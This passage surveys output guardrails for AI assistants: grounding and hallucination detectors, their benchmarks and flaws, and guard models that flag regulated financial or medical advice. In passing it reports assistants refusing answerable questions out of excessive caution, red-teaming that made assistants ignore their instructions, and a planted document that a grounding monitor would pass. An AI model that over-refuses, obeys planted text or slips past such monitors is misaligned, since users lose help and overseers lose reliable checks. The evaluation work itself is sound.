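Exact matching works better for figures and names. *VERITYGATE* (Gupta, 2026) tested a checker that uses no model. An LLM explains a credit card recommendation and lists the evidence records, names and numbers behind each claim, and a program looks them up in the data. The program rejected 80.3% of the claims from GPT-4o-mini and 47.9% of those from Claude Sonnet 4.6, but these are not error rates. After the models had one chance to repair their claims, at least 97% of the claims that still failed cited the wrong type of record. Human raters also accepted some figures that the program had rejected only because it treats 2400.0 and 2400.00 as different strings. The program also misses a false number in the explanation if the LLM leaves it off the list.

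An entailment classifier is a model trained on pairs of texts to label whether the first supports the second, contradicts it or does neither. The software usually cuts a long source into pieces, pairs each piece with a sentence from the reply and keeps the highest support score. Given ACME's policy, a good classifier would label "Returns are open for 60 days" a contradiction and "Going up half a size often helps" neither. MiniCheck is a small checker of this type, trained on synthetic examples of supported and unsupported claims. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes LettuceDetect, which labels individual words, so it can show where the problem is in a reply.

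Other checks have an LLM split the reply into claims, and a classifier or judge compares each with the source. The results combine into a grounding score:

grounding score = supported claims / all claims.

Suppose ACME's assistant writes, "Returns are free. The item must be unworn and in its original packaging. You have 60 days from delivery. After the deadline, staff may offer store credit."

| Claim | ACME's policy | Result |
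|---|---|---|
| Returns are free | Free of charge before the deadline | Supported |
| The item must be unworn | Same | Supported |
| The item must be in its original packaging | Same | Supported |
| The customer has 60 days from delivery | 30 days from delivery | Not supported |
| After the deadline, staff may offer store credit | Same | Supported |

The score is 4/5, or 0.8. A guardrail with a threshold of 0.7 would release the reply, even though the customer will act on its one false claim. Adding five true sentences from the policy would raise the score to 0.9 without making the reply safer. The score also depends on how the LLM splits the text. If it treats the two conditions about the item as one claim, the same reply scores 3/4. A company that wants to stop false promises would do better to block a reply when any important claim fails.

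Kamelhar (2026), in *GSAR*, proposes a weighted score for reports on computer failures, which treats contradicted claims separately from unsupported ones. With equal weights for all kinds of evidence, and leaving out a category for compatible alternative explanations, it becomes

*S* = supported / (supported + unsupported + ρ × contradicted),

where ρ lies between 0 and 1. ACME's policy contradicts the 60-day claim, so with ρ = 0.5 the reply scores 4/4.5, or 0.89. A contradicted claim therefore lowers the score less than one the source never mentions. For promises about refunds, this is the wrong way round.

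A checker that sees the reply may tend to agree with it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MARCH*, avoid this by turning each claim into a question and an answer. The 60-day claim would become "How many days does a customer have to return an item?" with the answer "60". A separate checker receives the question and the policy, but not the reply, and answers "30". Comparing the two answers exposes the error. Li and colleagues use this method to train a model, penalising it if even one claim fails, but a guardrail could make the same comparison before the user sees the reply.

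An LLM judge reads the source, the customer's question and the reply, then decides whether the source fully supports the reply. The software can use the judge's written verdict, or compare the probability the judge assigns to "yes" with a threshold. Judges can follow paraphrases and conditions that word matching misses, but each check requires another model call. Judges also need the source. When Gupta had GPT-4o compare pairs of explanations without the evidence behind them, it chose whichever came first in 83% of calls, and it preferred explanations written without detailed evidence to those the program had verified.

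Disagreement between repeated samples can reveal an invented fact, because a model that is guessing often guesses differently the next time. The software generates *K* answers to the same question and compares every pair. Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HalluGuard*, write the average agreement as

consistency = (sum of the similarities of all pairs) / (*K*(*K* − 1)/2).

If three of five answers give 30 days and two give 60, four of the ten pairs agree, so consistency is 0.4. A related measure, semantic entropy, is −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is the share of answers with each meaning. Here it is 0.67, and it would be zero if all five agreed. Neither measure compares the answers with the source, so five answers based on ACME's outdated returns page could all agree and pass.

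The last group of detectors uses a model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute for each token. Researchers collect activations for grounded and ungrounded replies and train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell them apart. The activations can come from the model that wrote the reply if the company runs that model itself. *Grounding Probes* (2026) instead takes them from a separate "observer" model that reads the source and the finished reply. A company that rents its assistant's model can use this method because it does not require that model's activations.

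### RAGTruth and LLM-AggreFact

Much of the recent evidence comes from two collections published in 2024. For RAGTruth, Niu and colleagues gave source texts to six language models and asked them to answer questions, summarise news and turn structured records into prose. Human annotators then read nearly 18,000 replies and marked the words that contradicted the source or went beyond it. The labels therefore apply to both whole replies and marked passages, as *RAGScope* (2026) notes, and a detector can flag the right reply but point to the wrong words.

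RAGTruth's main strength is that the models made its errors without being told to. Its standard test set has 2,700 replies, 450 from each model. But those models date from 2023 and earlier, and newer ones may make subtler mistakes.

LLM-AggreFact, by Tang and colleagues, combines existing datasets in which people judged whether a document supports a claim, and puts them in one format. The documents include news articles, meeting transcripts and retrieved web pages. The current version includes RAGTruth among its 11 datasets, so results on the two benchmarks are not independent. Tang and colleagues also released MiniCheck, a checker that roughly matched GPT-4 in 2024 at about one four-hundredth of the cost.

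LLM-AggreFact ranks systems by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported claims that a system accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. If 90% of claims are supported, a system that accepts everything is right 90% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing.

The benchmark scores single claims, but a guardrail has to pass or block a whole reply. Suppose a detector accepts 80% of supported claims, its mistakes are independent, and one rejected claim is enough to block a reply. A correct reply with five claims then has only a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of passing. A detector with a respectable balanced accuracy on the leaderboard could therefore block most good replies of this length.

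### Small detectors against LLM judges

On RAGTruth, small detectors come close to LLM judges. The two judges that Răduță and colleagues tested had AUROCs just under 0.85. *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (2026) reports 0.814 to 0.837 for detectors built on the activations of seven open models. Model size made little difference, even though the largest model has about 18 times as many parameters as the smallest. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model reached 0.822, and an 8-billion-parameter one reached 0.819. Training the detector on RAGTruth alone always gave better results than training it on a mixture of hallucination datasets, so a company may need labelled replies from its own assistant to get similar results.

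LLM judges remain hard to beat when a company has no labelled replies. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) compared five detectors on four collections, including a new one called TRIVIA+, and found that a plain LLM judge often rivalled detectors trained on labels. Every detector did much worse on sources longer than 5,000 characters, with F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) 0.09 to 0.23 lower than on short sources. AWS's grounding check accepts sources of up to 100,000 characters. RAGTruth's sources are too short to reveal the problem, so a company with long policy documents should test detectors on those documents or pass the detector only the relevant passages.

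High averages on LLM-AggreFact also hide weak results on the part of the benchmark made of news summaries and full-length articles. *GauntletScore* (2026), a report on a new fact-checker, gives the leaderboard results for this part. The six systems with the highest averages over the whole benchmark had a balanced accuracy of only 63.9% to 67.8% on it, where guessing would score 50%. The best score on this part was 76.45%, and the next best was 70.1%.

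Speed depends on the length of the text as well as the method. On RAGTruth, the smallest observer model in *Grounding Probes* took 60 milliseconds per reply, and the detector that the researchers paired it with took 81. When they included shorter texts from another collection, the observer model took 49 milliseconds and the detector took 37. Running the two side by side took a third longer than running the slower one alone. Either could run on every reply without the customer noticing. *RAGScope* proposes using an even faster check, which takes milliseconds, to decide which replies need a stronger judge.

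### LatentAudit

Yu, Xing and Han (2026), in *LatentAudit*, describe a check that reads the activations of the model writing the reply and takes less than a millisecond. It works in five steps:

1. The software records the model's activations in a middle layer as it writes the answer.
2. It picks the eight most distinctive tokens of the answer and averages their activations into one list of numbers, *a*.
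3. A small embedding model turns the retrieved text into another list of numbers, and a linear formula converts that list to the same length as *a*. The result is *d*.
4. The software measures the distance between *a* and *d*.
5. It flags the answer if the distance is above a threshold.

The distance is the Mahalanobis distance,

*D* = √((*a* − *d*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*a* − *d*)),

where Σ records how much the differences normally vary in each direction. Suppose the difference typically varies by 10 units in one direction and by 1 unit in another. A gap of 5 units in the first direction is ordinary and gives a distance of 0.5, while the same gap in the second is very unusual and gives a distance of 5.

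Yu and colleagues built a balanced test of 2,000 answers from each of three question-answering collections. They created all the bad cases by replacing the retrieved text with text that contradicted the answer. They fitted the method on 200 answers from each collection and tested it on the other 1,800. The table gives the results for medical questions from PubMedQA, with answers from Llama-3-8B.

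| Method | AUROC | F1 | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o judge | 0.948 | 0.881 | 5.3 s |
| LatentAudit | 0.942 | 0.869 | 0.77 ms |
| INSIDE (activations) | 0.908 | 0.841 | 3.8 ms |
| SAPLMA (activations) | 0.882 | 0.815 | 1.5 ms |
| SelfCheckGPT (ten repeated samples) | 0.871 | 0.804 | 28.5 s |
| Probabilities of the answer's tokens | 0.722 | 0.655 | None added |

LatentAudit's speed advantage is so large that measurement error is very unlikely to reverse it. Its near-tie with GPT-4o is less certain. Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o answer only "supported" or "unsupported". On a balanced test, two-way verdicts with an AUROC of 0.948 would have an F1 of at least 0.945, so the reported F1 of 0.881 cannot come from the same verdicts. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, and a current judge might do better.

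The cost comparison probably exaggerates the saving too. Yu and colleagues report a cost of $0.0006 per query for LatentAudit and $0.15 for the GPT-4o judge. At GPT-4o's list prices, $0.15 pays for tens of thousands of tokens, far more than a medical abstract and a short answer contain.

Yu and colleagues say the monitor needs no training, but it relies heavily on the linear formula, which they fit to the 200 calibration answers. Without that formula, the AUROC was 0.648. Fitting the formula to only 50 answers gave 0.912, so a company would need some examples from its own assistant, but not many.

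Real retrieval often returns text that is merely unhelpful, so Yu and colleagues also built a stress test. They took 400 well-supported answers from PubMedQA and 400 from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two documents, and made three faulty versions of each. The table shows the range of AUROCs across four models for telling each kind of faulty case from the well-supported ones.

| Fault | PubMedQA | HotpotQA |
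|---|---|---|
| Evidence and answer contradict each other | 0.994–0.998 | 0.986–0.993 |
| Evidence is on the same topic but from the wrong source | 0.954–0.971 | 0.965–0.976 |
| Evidence is incomplete | 0.922–0.976 | 0.821–0.855 |

Yu and colleagues tested incomplete evidence on HotpotQA by removing one of the two necessary documents, and this was by far the hardest case. ACME's equivalent would be a reply that promises a refund when the system has retrieved the general rule on returns but not the clause on final-sale items.

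In one medical example, the check rejects the answer that a therapy reduces mortality if its distance from the evidence exceeds about 5.4. The distance is 3.2 when the evidence is that the therapy "significantly reduced mortality" and 7.8 when the evidence is that it had no effect. When the evidence is only that researchers evaluated the therapy in 100 patients, the distance is 5.9, just enough to reject the answer. Yu and colleagues list this rejection as a false positive, although it is correct by their own labels.

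They also tested whether settings fitted on one collection work on the other. On PubMedQA, settings from HotpotQA gave an AUROC of 0.902, compared with 0.942 for PubMedQA's own settings. On HotpotQA, settings from PubMedQA gave 0.916, compared with 0.928 for HotpotQA's own. These results suggest that the ranking of answers carries over fairly well, but they don't show that the threshold does, because AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold. A company that moved the monitor from refund questions to delivery questions would still have to check how many good replies it blocked.

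### An outside test of Jev

Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe, takes some material and a list of questions and returns a probability for each possible answer instead of text. *Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested it through TypeSafe's public interface on ten kinds of AI failure, including hallucination. The six hallucination tests contained 1,164 cases and used Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, as the model under test.

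Guo and colleagues asked Jev a general question about whether the reply showed the failure, then tried questions tailored to each test. They picked the best tailored question on half of the cases and scored it on the other half, so that a lucky choice would not inflate the score.

| Test | Cases | Source of labels | AUROC, general question | AUROC, tailored question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | 300 | GPT-4o | 0.788 | 0.880 |
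| LLM-AggreFact, set A | 150 | People | 0.755 | 0.792 |
| LLM-AggreFact, set B | 150 | People | 0.886 | 0.879 |

Jev judged whether each claim in the two LLM-AggreFact sets was supported, with a balanced accuracy of 73.3% on set A and 79.3% on set B. Llama-3.2-3B scored 53.3% and 54.7% on the same claims, barely better than guessing, because it accepted nearly all of them. Jev would therefore be a useful check on a small model like this one, but it would still make many mistakes.

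The RAGTruth figures are not comparable with those for the activation detectors, because Guo and colleagues took the source texts from RAGTruth but generated new replies with Llama-3.2-3B and had GPT-4o label them. RAGTruth's human annotations cover only the original replies.

Jev's median response time was 0.31 seconds, with 11 questions in a typical call. Across 19 tests of various failures that normally use a paid LLM judge, with about 2,065 cases in total, one pass with Jev cost $0.30 and the judges cost $18.96, or about 0.015 and 0.9 cents per case. Much of the difference comes from the choice of judge. If every judge had cost as little as GPT-4o-mini, and Jev had answered only the general question, Jev would have been 12 times cheaper instead of 63.

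The cost-based threshold rule relies on accurate probabilities, and Jev's were closer to the true rates on hallucination than on most other failures. On LLM-AggreFact and SummEdits, a similar collection, they differed from the observed rates by an average of 7 to 12 percentage points. That is accurate enough for a threshold of 50%, but far too imprecise for the bank's threshold of 0.2%.

Jev made a different kind of mistake on conversations. In one test, users tried to get the assistant to accept a made-up detail. When a reply mentioned the detail only to retract it and admit the earlier mistake, Jev gave a 61% to 78% probability that the reply contained a hallucination. A guardrail with a 50% threshold would have released the error and then blocked the correction.

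### What planted errors and machine-made labels do to the scores

Planting errors takes little effort, and the researcher knows which replies are bad. But a detector may learn to recognise the method of planting. LatentAudit's results on contradictions show how much the method matters. With Llama-3-8B on PubMedQA, its check had an AUROC of 0.942 in the main test, where every bad case was a contradiction. In the stress test, the same check separated contradictions from supported answers with an AUROC of 0.998. The model and the source of the questions were also the same, so the likeliest explanation is that the researchers constructed the contradictions differently.

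Planted errors also tend to be more obvious than natural ones. A model that misreads a policy usually gets most of it right but drops a condition, as in the cases of incomplete evidence that LatentAudit found hardest. Similarly, *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* found that training on labels improved detectors less on RAGTruth, which contains natural errors, than on HaluEval, which contains hallucinations that a model was asked to generate. A company that tests its guardrail by inserting wrong numbers into good replies will probably overestimate how many real errors the guardrail catches.

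Labels from an LLM judge are also a problem, because the test then measures agreement with the judge. In a hypothetical test set of 1,000 replies, 200 are bad, but the judge labels 40 of those as good and makes no other errors. A perfect detector flags all 200, yet its measured precision is 80%. A detector that copies the judge flags 160 and appears perfect, although it misses a fifth of the bad replies.

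Guo and colleagues found mistakes of this kind in their RAGTruth labels. One reply added that an event "killed 224 people", a figure that was not in the source. Jev flagged the reply, but the test counted this as an error because GPT-4o had labelled the reply good. Guo and colleagues examined three RAGTruth disagreements in detail, and in all three GPT-4o had missed an unsupported addition. Three cases are too few to estimate how often this happens.

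The labels may also explain why tailoring the question helped much more on RAGTruth than on LLM-AggreFact. The tailored question that raised the AUROC from 0.788 to 0.880 was the instruction GPT-4o had followed to label the replies. Some of the gain may therefore come from reproducing GPT-4o's judgements of which replies were faithful, including its errors. With human labels, tailoring raised the AUROC by 0.037 on one set and lowered it slightly on the other.

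Published hallucination rates have the same weakness. Vectara, a company that sells RAG software, runs a public leaderboard on which its own detector scores models' summaries of documents. *GauntletScore* reports that the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had rates of 6.5% to 19.2% on October 22, 2026. These rates include the detector's false alarms and leave out the hallucinations it misses. They also describe summaries, so a shop cannot use them as the base rate for its refund answers.

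### Grounded and true are different properties

A reply can be grounded but false if ACME's returns page is outdated, or true but ungrounded if the supplied text leaves out the relevant fact. The table shows all four combinations for ACME, assuming it sells online in the UK, where customers generally have 14 days after delivery to cancel an order.

| | Supplied text supports the reply | Supplied text does not support the reply |
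|---|---|---|
| Reply is true | "You have 30 days to return it", from the current policy: released | "You have a legal right to cancel within 14 days", which the policy omits: blocked |
| Reply is false | "You have 60 days to return it", from last year's policy: released | "You have 60 days to return it", invented by the model: blocked |

The two false replies are identical, so no check that reads only the reply could tell them apart. A grounding check blocks one and releases the other because the document stores differ. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this limit for LatentAudit, which would also pass an answer based on a document that an attacker had planted. They suggest accepting only documents with a trusted signature. That would keep out the attacker's document, but ACME's old policy was once genuine and would also carry a valid signature. Expiry dates would be a better defence against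 the old policy.

An answer can come with sources that do not support it. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tested three RAG systems and found that about 2% of each system's answers were wrong even though retrieval had returned sources. Usually, the retrieved text did not settle the question, but the model answered anyway. A check that only confirms that a citation is present would miss all of these answers, but a good grounding check could catch many of them because the sources do not support them.

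The same study included questions whose answers were missing from the document store. Systems answered from the model's own memory, against the rules, in 0% to 98% of cases, depending on how the vendor had set the policy for answering or declining. Some of these answers may well be correct, but a strict grounding check would block them along with the invented ones. Of the 289 refusals by one product, CustomGPT.ai, on ordinary questions, 258 came when retrieval had returned no sources. The other 31 came with sources attached and are counted in the study as excessive caution.

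If ACME loosened its threshold to let the true statement about the 14-day right through, the invented 60-day window might also pass, since the policy supports neither. Adding the legal right to the document store would let the guardrail release the true statement and still block the invented one.

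## Tests of checks for regulated advice and other rule-breaking

A compliance check compares a reply with a rule, rather than with a source as a grounding check does. If the bank's assistant quotes a fund's charges correctly and adds "Buy it", the compliance check has to determine whether the reply amounts to investment advice. In a test at Bloomberg, the financial data company, general-purpose guard models from 2023 and 2024 missed at least three quarters of the rule-breaking replies. A newer model trained on financial regulations scored much higher, but its developers used the same process to build the test and the training data.

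### How a check applies a written list of rules

A guard model's prompt contains a list of forbidden categories, the conversation and an instruction to give a verdict. The model writes "safe" or "unsafe", and many models add the codes of the categories the text violates. One list, in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025), has 16 categories, including tailored financial advice, the unauthorised practice of law, malware and hate.

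An LLM judge can work from the same prompt without special training. A guard model, however, has learned its categories from labelled examples, so it may keep applying a category's old meaning after a company rewrites the description.

Developers have started to train guard models that can apply any policy a company writes. *AdaGuard* (2026) describes one that reads a policy and a conversation, writes a single analysis and lists the rules broken. A rule's wording can change the verdict. For example, if an assistant tries to issue a refund and the payment tool fails, it has broken a rule against attempting refunds but not a rule against completing them. A labelling prompt in *DynaGuard* (2025) covers one rule at a time and also requires a score for how ambiguous the rule is in the conversation being labelled. A compliance team could use these scores to find rules that need rewriting.

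*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten LLMs and five guard models on unfamiliar policies. Each of its 1,000 conversations comes with three policies of about 20 rules on average, and the model must name exactly the rules that the conversation breaks. When the rules were independent, the best model, GPT-5.5, named the exact set in 54.0% of cases. This fell to 35.3% when some rules made exceptions to others or added conditions, and to 12.9% when the policy also used invented concepts and terms.

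Exact matching is a harsh measure, because a model that judged each of 20 rules correctly 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 20 right in only 54% of cases. A guardrail can also confuse two rules and still be right to block the reply. The fall caused by exceptions is more worrying, because real policies contain many of them. A bank might forbid comments on individual funds but let the assistant quote charges from a fact sheet, unless the customer has asked which fund to choose. Some companies translate such policies into logic instead of relying on a model to interpret them.

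### Why "investment advice" is hard to define

In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission regulates investment advice, and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority regulates brokers' recommendations. *Between the Lines* (Li, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a study from the asset manager BlackRock, says such advice and recommendations typically involve a personalised call to buy, sell or hold specific securities. Whether a message qualifies depends on the customer's finances, goals and risk tolerance, and on the conversation so far. Deciding this requires legal precedent and expert judgement.

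The Bloomberg study *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a broader category that includes investment rankings and price forecasts, even if they are not personal. The table applies both descriptions to four invented replies.

| Reply | Personal call to act on a specific investment | Advice in Bloomberg's category |
|---|---|---|
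| "An index fund holds the shares in a market index." | No | No |
| "Analysts expect the shares to reach £50 by spring." | No | Yes |
| "Low-cost index funds are a good place to start." | No | Yes |
| "You retire in five years, so sell this fund and buy the bond fund." | Yes | Yes |

Keywords cannot reliably separate advice from information. "You can buy units until noon" contains the word "buy" but only states a fact. "That fund suits people who retire in about five years" contains no instruction, but it works as a recommendation to a customer who has just mentioned retiring in five years.

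The question can also change what a reply means. Gehrmann and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for an accountant to help them avoid audits, and an assistant that replies that a company "is great at that". The reply sounds harmless on its own, so a check that receives only the reply, as Databricks' judge does, could not detect the problem.

The rules also differ between companies. An investment manager may be in business to give advice, but a software vendor whose assistant gives the same advice may unintentionally become an adviser. A recommendation may still break the rules after a guardrail adds "this is not advice" to it. AILuminate, a general safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, accepts specialised advice that comes with a disclaimer, but Gehrmann and colleagues warn that this may not satisfy the rules for financial firms.

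### General guard models on financial replies

Gehrmann and colleagues collected their data at four red-teaming events, where participants tried to make several assistants misbehave. The assistants answer from retrieved news and company filings. At least three annotators labelled each question and reply, and the majority decided. Of the 7,340 replies, 772 were unsafe under a list of risks that included financial advice, market misconduct, leaks of confidential information and defamation.

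The researchers tested Meta's Llama Guard and Llama Guard 3, NVIDIA's AEGIS and Google's ShieldGemma. They ran each model with its standard prompt, then again with descriptions of the missing financial categories added. They also tried 649 ordinary business questions written by experts, none of which should have triggered a guardrail.

| Guard model | Prompt | Recall on replies | Precision on replies | Ordinary questions flagged |
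|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Standard | 1% | 25% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Standard | 12% | 47% | 0.2% |
| AEGIS | Standard | 11% | 32% | 0.5% |
| ShieldGemma | Standard | 2% | 37% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard | Widened | 0% | 33% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Widened | 13% | 39% | 5.2% |
| AEGIS | Widened | 12% | 30% | 0.8% |
| ShieldGemma | Widened | 25% | 18% | 32.8% |

Describing the missing categories barely changed recall for three of the models. ShieldGemma's recall rose from 2% to 25%, but it then flagged about 213 of the 649 ordinary questions, a false-block rate of 32.8%. The recall and precision in the table imply that it also flagged about 13% of acceptable replies. If only 2% of replies were bad, fewer than one in 25 of its flags on replies would be right.

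The low recall partly results from how the test defines a bad reply. Of the 772 unsafe replies, 394 fell under "prompt injection and jailbreaking", which covers tricks that make an assistant ignore its instructions. One example is a reply that explains a country's economy in the voice of a pirate. Even the widened prompts did not mention this category, so the guard models had no instruction to look for it. But ShieldGemma also missed many replies outside this category. It caught about 193 unsafe replies in total, and even if all of them were among the other 378, it missed about half of those.

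With the widened prompt, ShieldGemma's recall on questions that asked for financial advice or help with transactions rose from 0% to 73%, so the model did respond to the new description. But it apparently could not distinguish these requests from ordinary financial questions, which use much of the same vocabulary. Gehrmann and colleagues suggest that training had tied the guard models too closely to their original categories.

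The models also performed poorly on some risks they were built to detect. Llama Guard 3's developers had reported an F1 of 0.94 on their own test, but its F1 was 0.34 on Bloomberg's category for violence, weapons, self-harm and similar topics. Bloomberg defines the category a little differently, but Gehrmann and colleagues believe this explains only a small part of the gap. A vendor's published score is therefore weak evidence of how well a guard model will work in a bank.

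### FinGuard and its regulatory categories

In *FinGuard*, Dou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on categories drawn from regulation, instead of adding financial categories to a general model. The team, from Alibaba Cloud and Soochow University, began with 3,120 public documents from Chinese financial regulators. An LLM extracted prohibited behaviours and examples of violations from each document, and software grouped the similar ones into categories. Three senior financial experts then separated overlapping categories, such as illegal fundraising and unauthorised investment advice, and added some that the software had missed. The final list has 11 categories and 35 subcategories.

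LLMs wrote questions for every subcategory, including disguised requests and harmless counterparts. For example, the harmless counterpart of "How to fabricate financial statements" was "How to identify fabricated financial statements". Many models answered the questions, including four without their safety training, and a panel of LLMs labelled the answers. FinGuard, a model with 8 billion parameters, was trained on these data. Three financial experts labelled a separate set of 1,050 pairs of questions and replies, and 1,020 of these were kept as a benchmark.

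| Model | F1 on replies |
|---|---|
| FinGuard | 85.43 |
| Qwen3Guard, strict setting | 73.49 |
| GPT-5.1 | 64.09 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 64.08 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash | 52.77 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 28.87 |
| Qwen3-8B, the model FinGuard started from | 22.91 |
| Qwen3Guard, loose setting | 19.42 |

FinGuard beat the best general models by about 21 points, although Qwen3.5-397B has roughly 50 times as many parameters. Qwen3Guard, a general guard model, came closest, but only in its strict setting. Switching to its loose setting, which treats controversial content differently, cut F1 from 73.49 to 19.42. A company that tested only the loose setting could wrongly dismiss Qwen3Guard for financial compliance.

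FinGuard had a large advantage in this comparison because its training data and the benchmark came from the same process. GPT-5.1 had the same list of categories in its prompt but no training on similar questions and replies. FinGuard's lead is therefore good evidence that training on a company's own categories helps, but FinGuard could score much lower on real conversations.

F1 is also a poor guide to how often a check will block acceptable replies in use. About 31% of the replies in the benchmark are unsafe. If FinGuard's precision and recall are equal, it wrongly flagged about 6.5% of the acceptable replies. With the same error rates, its precision would be about 21% if only 2% of replies were unsafe.

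Dou and colleagues also tested FinGuard on rules it had not been trained on. They took ten policy documents from new sources and had experts write 100 questions that would violate them. FinGuard's F1 was 68.42 at first and 93.62 after further training on questions it generated from the documents. Because all 100 questions were unsafe, precision was automatically 100%, and the scores mean that FinGuard caught 52 questions at first and 88 afterwards. Recall improved greatly, but the test included no harmless questions, so it cannot show whether FinGuard had just become more likely to flag any question.

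Much of the benchmark concerns deliberate misconduct, such as money laundering, lending fraud and falsified data. In one reply, the assistant endorses a way to pull clients' credit records without the normal approval. A bank could use FinGuard to check an assistant for its own staff. The results are less relevant to an assistant that might accidentally recommend a fund to a customer.

### What a check on the question misses

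The experts labelled each question and each reply separately, so one can estimate how well a perfect input guardrail would substitute for an output guardrail.

| | Reply is safe | Reply is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Question is safe | 24.2% | 2.9% |
| Question is unsafe | 44.9% | 28.0% |

An input guardrail that blocked every unsafe question and no others would miss the 2.9% of pairs in which a safe question led to an unsafe reply, or about 30 of the 315 unsafe replies. It would also stop the 44.9% of pairs in which the assistant handled an unsafe question properly, or about 458 of the 705 safe replies. For example, a customer who asked how to hide income from a lender would not get a useful reply explaining why this is illegal.

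Unsafe replies to safe questions would probably make up a larger share of all unsafe replies in real use than in the benchmark. In the benchmark, 73% of the questions are unsafe because the developers wrote them to seek violations, whereas most bank customers ask acceptable questions. About 11% of the safe questions in the benchmark led to unsafe replies, compared with 38% of the unsafe ones. If these rates held for traffic in which 1% of questions were unsafe, more than 96% of the unsafe replies would follow safe questions. The 11% is probably too high for a real bank, since some of the models that answered had lost their safety training. But even if only 1% of safe questions led to unsafe replies, those replies would still be the majority, and an input guardrail would miss them.

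### When experts disagree about the rules

The three experts who labelled FinGuard's benchmark initially agreed on 86.9% of the 1,050 pairs and disagreed on about 138. After discussion, they revised 108 labels and discarded 30 pairs they still could not agree on.

Removing those 30 pairs gives the benchmark clearer labels but also makes it easier than live use. A live guardrail cannot discard a conversation when the rule is unclear. It has to release the reply, block it or pass it to a person, who may not know the right answer either.

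Disagreement also limits how precisely a company can set its threshold. The bank in the earlier cost example should block any reply with more than a 0.2% chance of being unauthorised advice. To check probabilities that small, it would need labels that are wrong far less often than once in 500. If trained experts initially disagree on about one pair in eight, a single reviewer's labels are far too unreliable for this. The bank could have several reviewers label each conversation, record their disagreements, and always send disputed types of reply to a person.

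### Advice that emerges over several turns

An assistant can also give advice without explicitly recommending anything in any single reply. Li and colleagues at BlackRock compared two ways this can happen. In "sequential" dialogues, the user pushes step by step towards an explicit request. In "contextual" dialogues, every turn looks harmless, but the conversation as a whole suggests what to do.

GPT-4o wrote most of the dialogues, and a group of AI agents wrote about a sixth of them as deliberately difficult ones. Half had five turns and half had ten. GPT-4o-mini supplied the labels. An LLM judge read each whole dialogue and decided whether it contained investment advice. The researchers tried the judge with no examples in its prompt, with six labelled dialogues chosen at random, and with the six most similar to the dialogue under test. The table gives the judge's recall.

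| Examples in the prompt | Sequential, short | Sequential, long | Contextual, short | Contextual, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Six at random | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Six most similar | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.84 |

Without examples, the judge missed more than half of the long contextual dialogues, but it missed about one in six when given the most similar examples. Each figure is based on roughly 120 dialogues that contain advice, so the doubling from 0.42 to 0.84 is far too large to be due to chance. The difference between 0.54 and 0.42 is less certain.

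Li and colleagues report no false-positive rate. They chose recall because missing advice can harm a firm more than a false alarm, though they acknowledge that a company would also have to consider false positives. Recall alone cannot show whether the examples helped the judge recognise distributed advice or just made it flag more dialogues, with or without advice. The dataset includes dialogues without advice, so the same experiment could have distinguished the two explanations.

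The labels are also questionable. In the study's sample contextual dialogue, the user asks what affects high-yield bonds, how volatile markets affect their performance, how to manage risk, what yield means and how to diversify. The assistant gives textbook answers. The user mentions no savings, age or goals, and the assistant names no product. Li and colleagues suggest that a user might infer a personal strategy from these answers, but the judge's instructions exempt general financial concepts and educational content. A compliance officer could reasonably approve the conversation. If many contextual dialogues are like this one, some of the judge's decisions that were counted as misses were correct.

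Synthetic data may make the task easier in other ways. GPT-4o followed separate instructions to write dialogues with and without advice, and the instructions for dialogues without advice suggested a disclaimer for questions the assistant could not answer safely. A judge given similar examples could learn to recognise the two styles of writing. Real customers change the subject, make mistakes and return the next day, so a bank would need to test the method on its own transcripts, labelled by compliance staff.

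A guardrail for contextual advice has to receive the whole conversation and repeat the check before each reply. If each check wrongly flags 2% of acceptable replies and the errors are independent, about 18% of ten-turn conversations will have at least one false block. The company may not be able to use uncertainty scores to choose which cases need human review, because BlackRock's judge was often highly confident even when it was wrong about contextual dialogues.

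### Medical advice

Health advice is easier to detect if its definition does not depend on personal circumstances. In *Backprompting*, Cheng, Gentile and colleagues (2025) define it for IBM's detector as any explicit recommendation about what a person should do, whether helpful or harmful. To get training examples that resemble an assistant's replies, they gave an LLM existing health texts, had it write the question each text would answer, and then had it write new answers to those questions.

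IBM's detector, which has 400 million parameters, had a precision of 89.9% and a recall of 85.1%, compared with 79.5% and 93.4% for GPT-4o. These percentages are consistent with a test of 402 texts, 241 of which contained advice. If so, IBM's detector wrongly flagged 23 of the 161 texts without advice (14%), and GPT-4o wrongly flagged 58 (36%). If only 2% of texts contained advice, precision would be about 11% for IBM's detector and 5% for GPT-4o. IBM's detector is better at avoiding false blocks, but at that rate most of its flags would be wrong, even with this simple definition.

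The closest medical counterpart to a financial output guardrail is a Google system described in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett et al., 2025). Its assistant asks patients about their symptoms but must not give individual medical advice, which the paper defines as a patient-specific diagnosis or recommendation for treatment, tests or other care. A second agent checks every reply before the patient sees it and can revise it up to three times. A doctor later reviews the case and decides what to tell the patient.

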